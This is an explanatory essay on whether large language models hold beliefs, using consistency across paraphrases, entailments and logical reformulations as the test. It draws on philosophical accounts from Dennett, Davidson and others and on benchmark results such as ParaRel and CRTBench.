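# Consistency across paraphrases and entailments as a measure of belief in language models

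## Why one answer is not enough to show a belief

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program can believe anything. Under one proposed test, a model believes a claim only if its answers agree when people reword the question and when they ask about what the claim implies.

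*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a real transcript that shows why one answer is not enough to establish a belief. A question-answering model answered "yes" when asked whether oxygen is colourless, but "blue" when asked what colour oxygen is. It then answered that plants produce oxygen, but gave "green" as the colour of the gas that plants produce.

An examiner who stopped after the first question would have credited that model with a true belief about the colour of oxygen, while one who asked only the last two would have credited it with a false one. The second answer is defensible, since liquid oxygen is pale blue, but green is wrong. Nothing in the transcript shows which answer, if any, was the model's real opinion and which were slips.

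### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, illustrates this with the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". The user wants to know about an event in 1969, while the model computes which words are likely to follow the prompt, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" happens to be a good answer to both questions. In Shanahan's simple chat system, the developers place the user's question inside a hidden script of a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable assistant, because the likely continuation of such a script is a reply.

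One source of variation is how the program picks tokens. It can always take the most probable token (deterministic decoding), or it can sample, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. With sampling, the same question can get a different answer each time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

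Models guess because of how they are trained. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the distribution of language in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, they expect a rate of false answers at least as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. In the second stage, post-training, training on human ratings pushes models to some extent towards claims that are true and do not contradict each other, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) note in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. But most of the tests developers use to judge their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing confidently than by admitting it doesn't know.

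A model's answer can depend on how a question is worded, even without random sampling. Each rewording is a different string of tokens, with its own probabilities for what comes next. Training may make these probabilities similar across rewordings, but it does not guarantee this. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with deterministic decoding and found that answers often changed with the phrasing.

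Researchers disagree about how much this mechanical account settles about belief. Shanahan treats it as a reason for caution with words like "knows" and "believes". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) takes the other side, arguing that describing a model as predicting tokens, rather than as only doing linear algebra, already moves up one level of description, and that the reasons for that move are also reasons to go a little further.

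### Propositions and what follows from them

A proposition is the claim, true or false, that a sentence expresses. "Eagles are birds" and "An eagle is a type of bird" express the same proposition, so they are paraphrases. Sentences in different languages can also express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss".

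One proposition entails another when the first cannot be true without the second being true. Strictly, "eagles are birds" entails "eagles lay eggs" only when combined with the premise that birds lay eggs. Most of the consequences that researchers test need an extra premise like this, and it is often a rule of thumb with exceptions, such as "birds fly", which is false of penguins. Kassner and colleagues therefore give each rule a weight for how firmly they expect it to hold.

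Two propositions contradict each other when one must be true and the other false, as with "eagles are birds" and "it is not the case that eagles are birds". Looser conflicts also matter in practice, such as the one between "eagles are birds" and "eagles are mammals", which cannot both be true but could both be false.

The contrapositive of a conditional swaps its two parts and negates both, which gives an equivalent statement. For example, the contrapositive of "if something is an eagle, it is a bird" is "if something is not a bird, it is not an eagle". Someone who accepts the first statement and denies that bats are birds has to deny that bats are eagles. The contrapositive is easy to confuse with the plain reversal, "if something is a bird, it is an eagle", which is false because sparrows are birds but not eagles.

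### The two-part test

Kassner and colleagues say that a system can "(appear to) believe" a proposition if its answers are consistent with that proposition and with its other beliefs. In practice, they expect the system to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question, such as "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?". They also expect it to answer correctly about the proposition's implications, such as that eagles lay eggs and have feathers, as far as its other knowledge and reasoning ability allow.

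Each half of the definition has its own measure. Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of same-meaning questions that a model answers the same way. Entailment consistency is how often a model that accepts a proposition also accepts what follows from it. The consistency threshold, which is how high either number must be before we can say a model has a belief, matters a good deal, but the definition does not set it.

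The oxygen model does badly on consistency across both paraphrases and entailments. Its first two questions are not strict paraphrases, but a yes to "Is oxygen colourless?" also answers what colour oxygen is. And if plants produce oxygen and oxygen is colourless, then the gas that plants produce is colourless.

The allowance for other knowledge makes a failure on the second half ambiguous. A model that denies that eagles lay eggs may not believe that eagles are birds, or it may believe this but not know that birds lay eggs. The word "correct" is also awkward, because beliefs can be false. If a model believes that swallows are fish and says that they have gills, its answer is wrong, but it is behaving just as a believer would. The second half makes sense only if "correct" means correct assuming the proposition is true.

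The test relies on the ordinary idea that people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these standing beliefs and distinguishes them from occurrent beliefs, which are at the front of someone's mind. Eve's belief that birds are cute is occurrent while she watches a sparrow and thinks so, and standing when she attends to something else. On one family of philosophical views, a standing belief consists of a set of dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, which are to assent to a proposition in the right circumstances, to be surprised if it turns out false, to rely on it in carrying out plans, and to assent to a second proposition when shown that the first implies it. An answer to one question exercises one of these dispositions once. People may also fail to express a belief for reasons unrelated to whether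 they hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. So even for people, the evidence for a belief is a pattern of responses, and that pattern may have gaps.

### Why attribute beliefs at all

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that the reason to attribute beliefs is that doing so predicts behaviour. His strategy in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, someone overhears Mrs Gardner's telephone call and learns that her husband is coming home early with the boss and will pick up a bottle of wine. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A physicist working from the motions of particles would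 need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction.

On Dennett's view, anything is a believer in the full sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. This condition excludes a lectern, for example. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but that description predicts nothing we did not already know.

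In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) apply the argument to language models, borrowing a later remark of Dennett's about raccoons. Dennett says that we draw the same inferences about what a raccoon will do from its inner state as we would from a belief, even if we prefer to call that state a "registration" or a "data-structure".

Consistency matters on this view because saying that the oxygen model believes oxygen is colourless is useful if it helps predict the model's other answers about colour. In the transcript, it would have predicted two of them wrongly. Dennett's strategy starts by assuming that an agent believes everything its beliefs imply and has no contradictory beliefs, then relaxes this assumption as the case requires. When people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks the strategy gives no stable answer and there is no fact of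 the matter about exactly which beliefs they have. There may likewise be no fact of the matter about whether the model believes oxygen is colourless.

### Consistency, accuracy and confidence

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who says that eagles are mammals, however the question is worded, and also says that they suckle their young has a coherent but false view of eagles. A stable accuracy score can also hide inconsistent answers. Faghih and colleagues put short factual questions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It answered 38.3% correctly in their original wording, and 38.4% when the researchers took the most common result across several rewordings of each question. Yet for nearly 30% of the questions, the answers to the rewordings did not all receive the same grade of correct, incorrect or not attempted, and these gains and losses cancelled out in the overall score.

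Models tend to be more consistent when they are correct. On one set of factual questions, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues found that models gave matching answers to about 92% of paraphrase pairs when the original answer was right, and to about 61% when it was wrong. This gives some reason to hope that a model's correct answers are also stable across paraphrases, but the models often repeated their wrong answers too.

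Confidence is how strongly a model favours one answer to one wording. Researchers often estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer recurs. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples, the highest possible confidence by this measure. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it saw other supposed agents agree on Jacob Palis.

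A person might also give way to a unanimous group, sometimes reasonably, so the drop does not prove that the model had no belief to begin with. But it does undermine the assumption that a model that has given the same answer every time will keep giving it when the context changes.

A forecaster can also be consistent without being confident. One who gives a 60% chance of rain and a 40% chance of no rain is unsure, but the two figures are consistent because they add up to 100%. Philosophers call such a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, a credence. A language model's credence is hard to measure because, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues point out, the model can express it in two ways. It can assign 80% probability to the words "Cowboy Carter" as the name of Beyoncé's last album, or it can assign 100% probability to a sentence that names the album with a stated confidence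 of 80%. Nobody knows which of these, if either, reflects the model's actual state.

### Editing a model's beliefs

Whether a model has beliefs matters in practice for model editing, which means changing a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a fact, usually by altering its weights (the numbers set by training). Developers want this to correct mistakes, keep up with events or remove sensitive information without retraining the model. Most of the task is changing the answers that depend on the new one and keeping the rest the same. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues give the example "A viper is a vertebrate". If an edit makes a model judge this sentence true instead of false, the model should also judge "Vipers are vertebrates" true and say that a viper has a brain. Its answers on whether vipers are venomous, or whether Chile is a country, should not change.

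These demands make sense only if the separate answers share an underlying basis, so that changing it would change every answer that depends on it. If the model instead produces each answer separately from the wording of the question, an editor can replace one answer but has no reason to expect the others to change. A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret, because the method may be faulty or there may have been no belief to edit.

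Hase, Hofweber and colleagues consider the possibility that a model is an agent with its own single set of beliefs, which post-training has turned towards the truth. The model may instead be an agent simulator, which produces what various speakers would say without holding one set of beliefs itself. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a related view in *The Persona Selection Model*, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Or the model may be a database that people fill and consult, in which case the people who built it are responsible when two entries conflict.

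## Definitions that make coherence a condition of belief

Kassner and colleagues offered their two-part test as a working definition. Some philosophers have a deeper reason for it, because they hold that a belief cannot exist on its own. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turn that idea into a formal definition for language models in *Defining Knowledge*. They start with the common practice in computer science of saying that a model knows a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is ___". But a model that answers Berlin there may answer Hamburg for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___".

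The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief. One objection is that a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. Sartwell replies that a guess isn't a belief, because a belief exists only as part of a system of beliefs. For example, nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, without related beliefs, such as some idea of what a prime is.

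### Belief+

Fierro and colleagues distinguish two notions. A model "believes" a proposition p if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. The comparison matters because a model gives fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. The stronger notion, based on Sartwell, is belief+. A model believes+ p if:

1. it believes p;
2. it believes every proposition that p entails;
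3. it believes no proposition that entails not-p.

Paraphrases don't need a separate condition because they entail each other, so the second condition covers both halves of Kassner and colleagues' test. The third condition excludes a model that answers yes to everything, which would meet the first two.

A model that believes+ a proposition also believes+ everything the proposition entails. Suppose a model believes+ p, and p entails q. By the second condition, the model believes q. It also believes whatever q entails, because p entails that too. And it believes nothing that rules out q, because anything that rules out q also rules out p. So it believes+ q. Therefore, a model that lacks belief+ in even one consequence of p lacks belief+ in p.

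### The platypus example

Fierro and colleagues illustrate the definition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They used deterministic decoding and instructed the model to aim to be truthful. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals and said that they have fur. It also said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, those last two answers entail that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore breaks the third condition and does not believe+ that platypuses are mammals.

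This verdict is open to dispute. People usually say "mammals do not lay eggs" in the way they say "birds fly", with exceptions in mind, and on that reading the answers do not conflict. The model's other answers give some support to both this reading and the strict one. When the researchers asked what a mammal is, the answer included live birth as a key characteristic. When they asked for a step-by-step explanation of whether platypuses are mammals, the answer was that platypuses lay eggs, unlike most other mammals, and belong to a group of egg-laying mammals called monotremes.

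The researchers also built the offending proposition by joining two answers, without asking the model whether it accepted the combination. The third condition concerns single propositions, so the model fails it only if believing two things separately means believing them together. That assumption seems harmless for two beliefs but less so for hundreds, as in the preface paradox, where an author believes every sentence in a book and also believes that the book contains a mistake.

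The model passes a weaker definition, which Fierro and colleagues draw from the philosopher J. L. Austin. For Austin, knowledge is belief that helps someone make correct and relevant predictions. Here only relevant consequences count, and the model has to believe them only with high probability. The suggested figure is 0.95:

P(the model believes q, given that p entails q) > 0.95

The researchers conclude that Llama knows in this sense that platypuses are mammals, on the grounds that most mammals do not lay eggs. But the formula depends on how many of p's consequences the model believes, not on how many mammals fit a generalisation. A handful of questions also could not establish the 95% figure. A tester who drew consequences at random would need 59 passes in a row to rule out a true rate of 95% or lower at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers present the platypus only as a simple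 example and say that a real test should sample many more propositions.

Fierro and colleagues leave open what a consequence must be relevant to, which might be the original proposition or some task. In model editing, for example, a change to the football club that Lionel Messi plays for should also change the model's answers about his league and the country he lives in. Researchers who test this check only facts a step or two away from the edit. Fierro and colleagues likewise regard belief banks, external stores of a model's answers that a solver can revise, as approximations of belief+, because they cover a sample of consequences and may still contain conflicts.

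### Nobody believes every consequence

No human meets the second condition of belief+. "Eagles are birds" entails "eagles are birds or Paris is in Peru", and we can keep adding alternatives forever. A defender of the definition could say that people hold these trivial beliefs as standing beliefs, since they would agree to each one immediately.

That defence fails for harder consequences. A mathematical truth is true in all circumstances, so every proposition entails it. "Eagles are birds" therefore entails that 7,919 is a prime number. Someone who has no opinion on whether 7,919 is prime does not believe+ anything, including that eagles are birds.

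The third condition can rule out just as many beliefs. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege that the axioms of Frege's system for arithmetic led to a contradiction. In standard logic a contradiction entails everything, including that eagles are not birds. If Frege believed those axioms taken together, he believed+ nothing when the letter arrived. Frege obviously had beliefs, so belief+ is too strict a requirement for having them.

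Full coherence can still serve as an ideal to measure against, like the perfect rationality that Dennett starts from. The infinite number of implications is not a problem in practice, because someone predicting a person's behaviour needs to consider only whether that person will reach the few implications that matter in the situation. The weaker definition is similarly restricted to relevant consequences.

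Another way to relax the condition is to count a consequence against a believer only if they reject it after someone has shown them why it follows. One of the dispositions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with belief has this form. The person who has never thought about 7,919 would then still count as having their belief about eagles, and Llama's step-by-step answer would count in its favour. However, the explanation may reveal the answer, so a model could pass by agreeing with the examiner.

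### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, recruited through mailing lists, research groups and personal contacts. Of these, 50.4% called themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. The respondents read an invented story in which a scientist uses forensic and DNA analysis to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They rated statements about what it is to know this, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

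| Knowledge is... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| true belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that we cannot analyse into belief and other parts | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| true belief that results from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
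| belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The two groups also disagreed about language models. Only 11% of the philosophers said models have knowledge now, and 54% said they do not. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% no. More people in both groups said models could have knowledge in theory: 24% of philosophers (with 33% against) and 55% of computer scientists (with 21% against). Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities in general can know things.

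The survey reveals little about coherence, though, because the researchers kept the statement about true belief brief and left out the requirement that a believer also accept the consequences. They suggest that some philosophers may have rejected the statement because of this omission, and they worry that the word "useful" put people off the definition based on predictions. The sample was also small. There were about 38 computer scientists, so each person's answer moves that column by nearly three percentage points.

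### Coherence as one condition of four

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) apply their conditions to a model's internal representations instead of its answers. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can read every number a network computes, though, so they propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a way the network marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to produce its output. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

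They set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like. The first is accuracy. The marks should mostly be right about settled matters that the model has had ample opportunity to learn, because we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well. The model can still have false beliefs on other subjects. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts in a similar way, with simple, observable matters such as whether it is raining.

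Coherence requires the marks to agree across rewordings, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the marks changed with the wording, we could not say what the model believed. A sentence and its negation must have opposite marks, and the marks must also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

Uniformity means that a model marks truth in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic condition. A model that marked truth differently in each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them in a subject they had not already studied.

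The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the marks when it produces text. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is marked as false, and the model recommends the newspaper. The change in its recommendation would be evidence that the model was using the mark.

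All four conditions are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect perfect coherence from models any more than from people. They also do not think coherence is enough without the other three. Coherence is attractive because researchers can test for it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent believer's credences in the two possibilities add up to 1. This independence from the facts is also a weakness, because coherent beliefs need not match the actual world. If we marked every sentence as true or false in an imaginary world where Hamburg is the capital of Germany, the marks would never conflict.

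Herrmann and Levinstein give other properties that a coherent set of marks might be tracking, such as what most Westerners believe, or what is both true and easy to check. These properties are only roughly coherent. For instance, most people might accept one claim and most might accept another without most people accepting both. But a test made up of well-known facts would hardly distinguish these properties from truth.

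A weak test can pass a representation that marks every true sentence "false" and every false sentence "true". This happens if researchers check only that a sentence and its negation get opposite marks, because the marks are still opposite after the swap. Researchers can detect the swap by also testing sentences joined by "and", which cannot be true if one of their parts is false. For example, "Paris is in France and Toronto is in Peru" is false, so the swapped representation marks it "true", even though it marks the first part, "Paris is in France", as "false".

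The same weakness affects tests that use only questions and answers. A model that plays a flat-earther well could give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question and accept everything that follows from a flat Earth.

### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, take belief to be a state whose standard of correctness is truth. They do not think that carrying information is enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife but the snow doesn't know anything about it. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but they do not think that this is enough either. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, whereas someone who falsely believes it is mistaken, even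 if the belief gives them confidence in the kitchen.

A model that has only been through pretraining does not seem to have internal states whose function is to represent the world truly. Its states function to help predict text. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the training text better than the true one, a model with the false picture would be working as it should. So even a true picture of the world in such a model would not consist of beliefs.

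Post-training can change this by rewarding a model for truthful answers. The training then favours internal states that contribute to truthfulness, and truth can become part of those states' purpose. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could happen if developers connect a model to a camera or train it on text deliberately chosen for its truth. Training on text that just happens to be true would not give the states that purpose.

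Human raters reward what they think is true, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves and compare it with the old question of whether our senses show us the world or only how it appears. They conclude only that models trained on such ratings may well have beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument that models trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs. They point out that the goal of a system's training does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth about many things because doing so is useful. A pretrained model might also track the truth because this helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the model's truth-tracking states are beliefs, since a false state that predicted text well would not be defective. The disagreement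 is about whether belief depends on what a state does or on what it is supposed to do. If it depends on what the state is supposed to do, a model's answers alone cannot settle whether it has beliefs, because we also need to know how its developers trained it.

The standard of truth is also where the demand for coherence comes from. Someone who believes both p and not-p is bound to be wrong about one of them. To extend this to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a measure of a model's credence. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and define its credence as

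cr(p) = a / (a + d)

where a is the total probability that the model gives to ways of saying yes, and d is the total for ways of saying no. Evasive answers drop out. If a model gives 60% to yes, 20% to no and 20% to evasions, its credence is 0.75. The measure captures only what a model reveals in its answers, so it would not work on a model that lies.

This definition does not guarantee that the credences in p and not-p add up to 1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.6 in not-p. We can measure its error by adding the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one). If p is true, the error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. If p is false, it is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which do add up to 1, give errors of 0.32 and 0.72, so they are closer to the truth whether p is true or false. The philosopher James Joyce proved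 in 1998 that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case. This gives a system that aims at truth a reason to be coherent, but not a system that aims only to model text from the internet, since that text contains contradictions.

### Irrational or arational

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being arational from being irrational. A toaster is arational because standards of rationality do not apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the standards apply and the person fails to meet them. On this view, pretrained models are generally arational, while models that developers have trained to be truthful can be rational or irrational.

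This distinction creates a problem for measuring belief by consistency. A poor score is supposed to show that a model lacks a belief, but an irrational believer would also score poorly. For example, someone who says that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs and that no mammal lays eggs has inconsistent beliefs about platypuses, but we would not normally say that this person has no beliefs about them.

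A model might also give contradictory answers because it is faithfully reproducing contradictory training text, even if later training also pushed it towards the truth. Hofweber and colleagues say that researchers can separate these explanations only by controlling how coherent the training text is. In a related experiment, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text. Its probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in the text, which they take as a sign that standards of rationality have some effect on models.

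### Why belief needs some coherence

The best reply to the problem of the irrational believer is that irrationality requires a good deal of coherence. Davidson (1985), in *Incoherence and Irrationality*, describes coming home and walking into the neighbours' house by mistake. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being kind. He assumed that his own wife had rearranged the furniture and added some new pieces. He realised his mistake only when he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own.

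Davidson fell short of his own standards, since he would normally have looked for a better explanation much sooner. But we can tell that he believed he was at home because his other thoughts fit that belief so well. Davidson argues that beliefs are partly identified by such connections. The belief that it is about to rain tends to make people who want to stay dry take an umbrella. If they also believe that when it rains it pours, they expect a downpour. Without enough of these connections, there is no reason to call a state the belief that it is about to rain. The more irrational we take someone to be, the less clear it is what any of their beliefs are.

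Dennett (1971) reaches a similar conclusion in *Intentional Systems* by considering how we predict behavior. Suppose a mouse can see a cat at the left hole and cheese at another. We predict that it will go for the cheese because we assume it believes that there is a cat on the left and that it had better not go left if there is a cat there. Unless we also assume that the mouse puts these two beliefs together, they give us no basis for predicting what it will do. Dennett allows for creatures that reason well about some subjects and badly about others. We can describe their beliefs subject by subject, but the description gets more cumbersome with each new failure. Eventually we stop attributing beliefs to the creature and predict what it will do from how it is built.

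Wilder, who has started to study the psychology of language models, applies this reasoning to them using a scale. A system is at one end if we can't predict anything about its response to one situation from its response to another, and such a system cannot really be said to have beliefs. A perfectly rational agent is at the other end. People fall short of that ideal too, but Wilder thinks we need a standard like this, because we can make any behaviour look reasonable by attributing strange enough beliefs.

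This answers part of the objection. If a model contradicts itself on one subject, even repeatedly, but its other answers fit together, it may just be confused. But we have no basis for saying what it is confused about if its answers conflict on every subject.

Davidson also holds that a person can believe p and believe not-p by keeping the two beliefs apart, but that nobody can believe "p and not-p" while seeing that it has that form. Researchers could test this distinction by showing a model its contradictory answers side by side. A confused believer should give one of them up or explain why they do not really conflict, as Llama did when it said that monotremes are an exception. Either response would be some evidence of belief, though a model might also give up an answer just because people usually do when someone points out a contradiction.

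It is unclear how much coherence belief requires. A critic of Davidson might say that an outsider who knew a community's circumstances and moral code could make sense of it even if its beliefs were openly inconsistent. Davidson says that there is no fixed list of basic principles of rationality, and that nothing settles in advance how far someone can depart from them and still be intelligible. If so, the consistency threshold must be above zero, and below 100% if humans are to count as believers, but we can't derive a more exact value from these arguments.

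## Experiments that ask the same thing in different ways

Researchers use question batteries to measure how consistent a model is. A question battery is a set of questions whose answers should fit together if the model has a settled view of the subject.

### How a question battery works

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, an early set of tests that other researchers have since reused. ParaRel covers 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. Each relation has several sentence templates with the same meaning, such as "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y", for a total of 328 templates. The researchers replace X with a name, such as *Homeland*, and the model fills in Y. They let it choose only from the answers that their database holds for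 that relation, because it might otherwise answer "television", which is sensible but useless for the comparison.

To check the templates, the researchers asked graduate students whether pairs of filled-in sentences meant the same thing. The students accepted 95.5% of the intended paraphrases and rejected 98.3% of the control pairs, which had different meanings.

The paraphrase consistency score is the share of answer pairs that match. With n templates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a model fills four templates about one TV series with NBC, NBC, NBC and ABC. Only three of the six pairs match, so it scores 50%, although three of its four answers agree. This score makes sense only when a question has a single right answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names one and then the other has not contradicted itself. Elazar and colleagues therefore exclude such relations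 and score consistency on 31 of the 38 relations.

A score like this is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the model is. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, show why, using the chance that a model gets two wordings of a problem either both right or both wrong. Take a model that is right 80% of the time. If it solves 80% of the problems under every wording and fails the rest under every wording, this chance is 100%. If instead it gets every problem right under 80% of its wordings, the chance is

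0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

So 68% is the lowest score possible at that accuracy. If a model scored 70%, about 94% of the variation in whether it was right would come from the wording and only 6% from differences between problems, even though 70% might sound fairly consistent.

### Results from early models

BERT-large, a small model by current standards, was the most consistent model that Elazar and colleagues tested. It gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of paraphrases. It answered 48.1% of questions correctly in their original wording, but got only 29.5% of facts right under every wording. Depending on the wording, it gave the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, as Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg. Its consistency ranged from 92% for capital cities to 44% for ownership, so the average is a poor guide to whether it had a settled view of any particular subject.

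Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with larger models in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA had about nine times as many parameters as the smallest, but consistency rose only from 67% to 71%. A much smaller model that looked up passages in Wikipedia before answering scored 74%.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues measured both halves of the two-part test on models with about 100 million parameters. Paraphrase consistency was 69.5% on zsRE, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, and 25.8% on Wikidata5m, which they built from a database of facts. The second figure probably makes the models look worse than they were, because the prompts are stilted, such as "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to", and many have several right answers. Mary Good won more than one award, so a model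 could name a different correct one for each paraphrase and be counted as inconsistent.

The models were more consistent when their original answer was right than when it was wrong. The gap was larger on zsRE (92% against 61%) than on Wikidata5m (37% against 25%). It may arise partly because a question usually has more wrong answers to switch between than right ones.

To test consequences, Hase and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When the models judged the main statement correctly, they also judged the consequence correctly in 85.6% of cases. The researchers excluded all other cases because rejecting the main statement doesn't commit a model to either answer about the consequence. Octopuses, for instance, are not vertebrates but have brains.

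The result for contrapositives was much lower. When a model denied a consequence, it also denied the main statement only 16.5% of the time. In the other cases it still accepted the main statement, for example asserting that vipers are vertebrates while denying that they have brains. A conditional and its contrapositive are equivalent, but the two scores differ because they count the same failures against different totals. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs and accepts the main statement in 97 of them. Among those 97, it accepts the consequence in 83 and rejects it in 14, for an entailment score of 85.6%. In the other three pairs, it rejects both statements. It has therefore rejected 17 consequences, but it rejected the main statement in only three of those pairs, for a contrapositive score of 17.6%.

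The low figure of 16.5% is therefore not evidence that models reason worse backwards than forwards. It shows a connection between a model's answers only if it is higher than the model's overall rate of rejecting main statements, because a model that judged each statement separately would score that rate.

### Logical reformulations

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models with CRTBench, a battery of 350 question families. Each family has a base question and four reformulations. In one family, the premises are that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The base question is whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive ("If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining"). In another, the question is whether it is not the case that the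 ground is not wet. In a third, the question is whether the ground is not wet, so the right answer changes to no. The last puts the question in the passive voice. The model has to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and a family counts as consistent only if all five answers are right.

Each of the last three columns in the table below gives the percentage of families in which the model got both the base question and that column's reformulation right.

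| Model | Base question right | Whole family right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
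| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered almost every base question correctly but failed about two families in five. It made few errors on the passive voice and many on contrapositives and double negations. The scoring widens the gap between base accuracy and consistency, since one wrong answer fails a whole family. However, OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained specifically for reasoning, got nearly everything right under the same rule.

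Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4's overall consistency was 86.6% with reasoning effort set to either none or high. But high effort raised consistency from 50% to 94% on families built around stacked negations and lowered it from 92% to 20% on families about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"). With high effort, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Without reasoning, it gave that answer five times.

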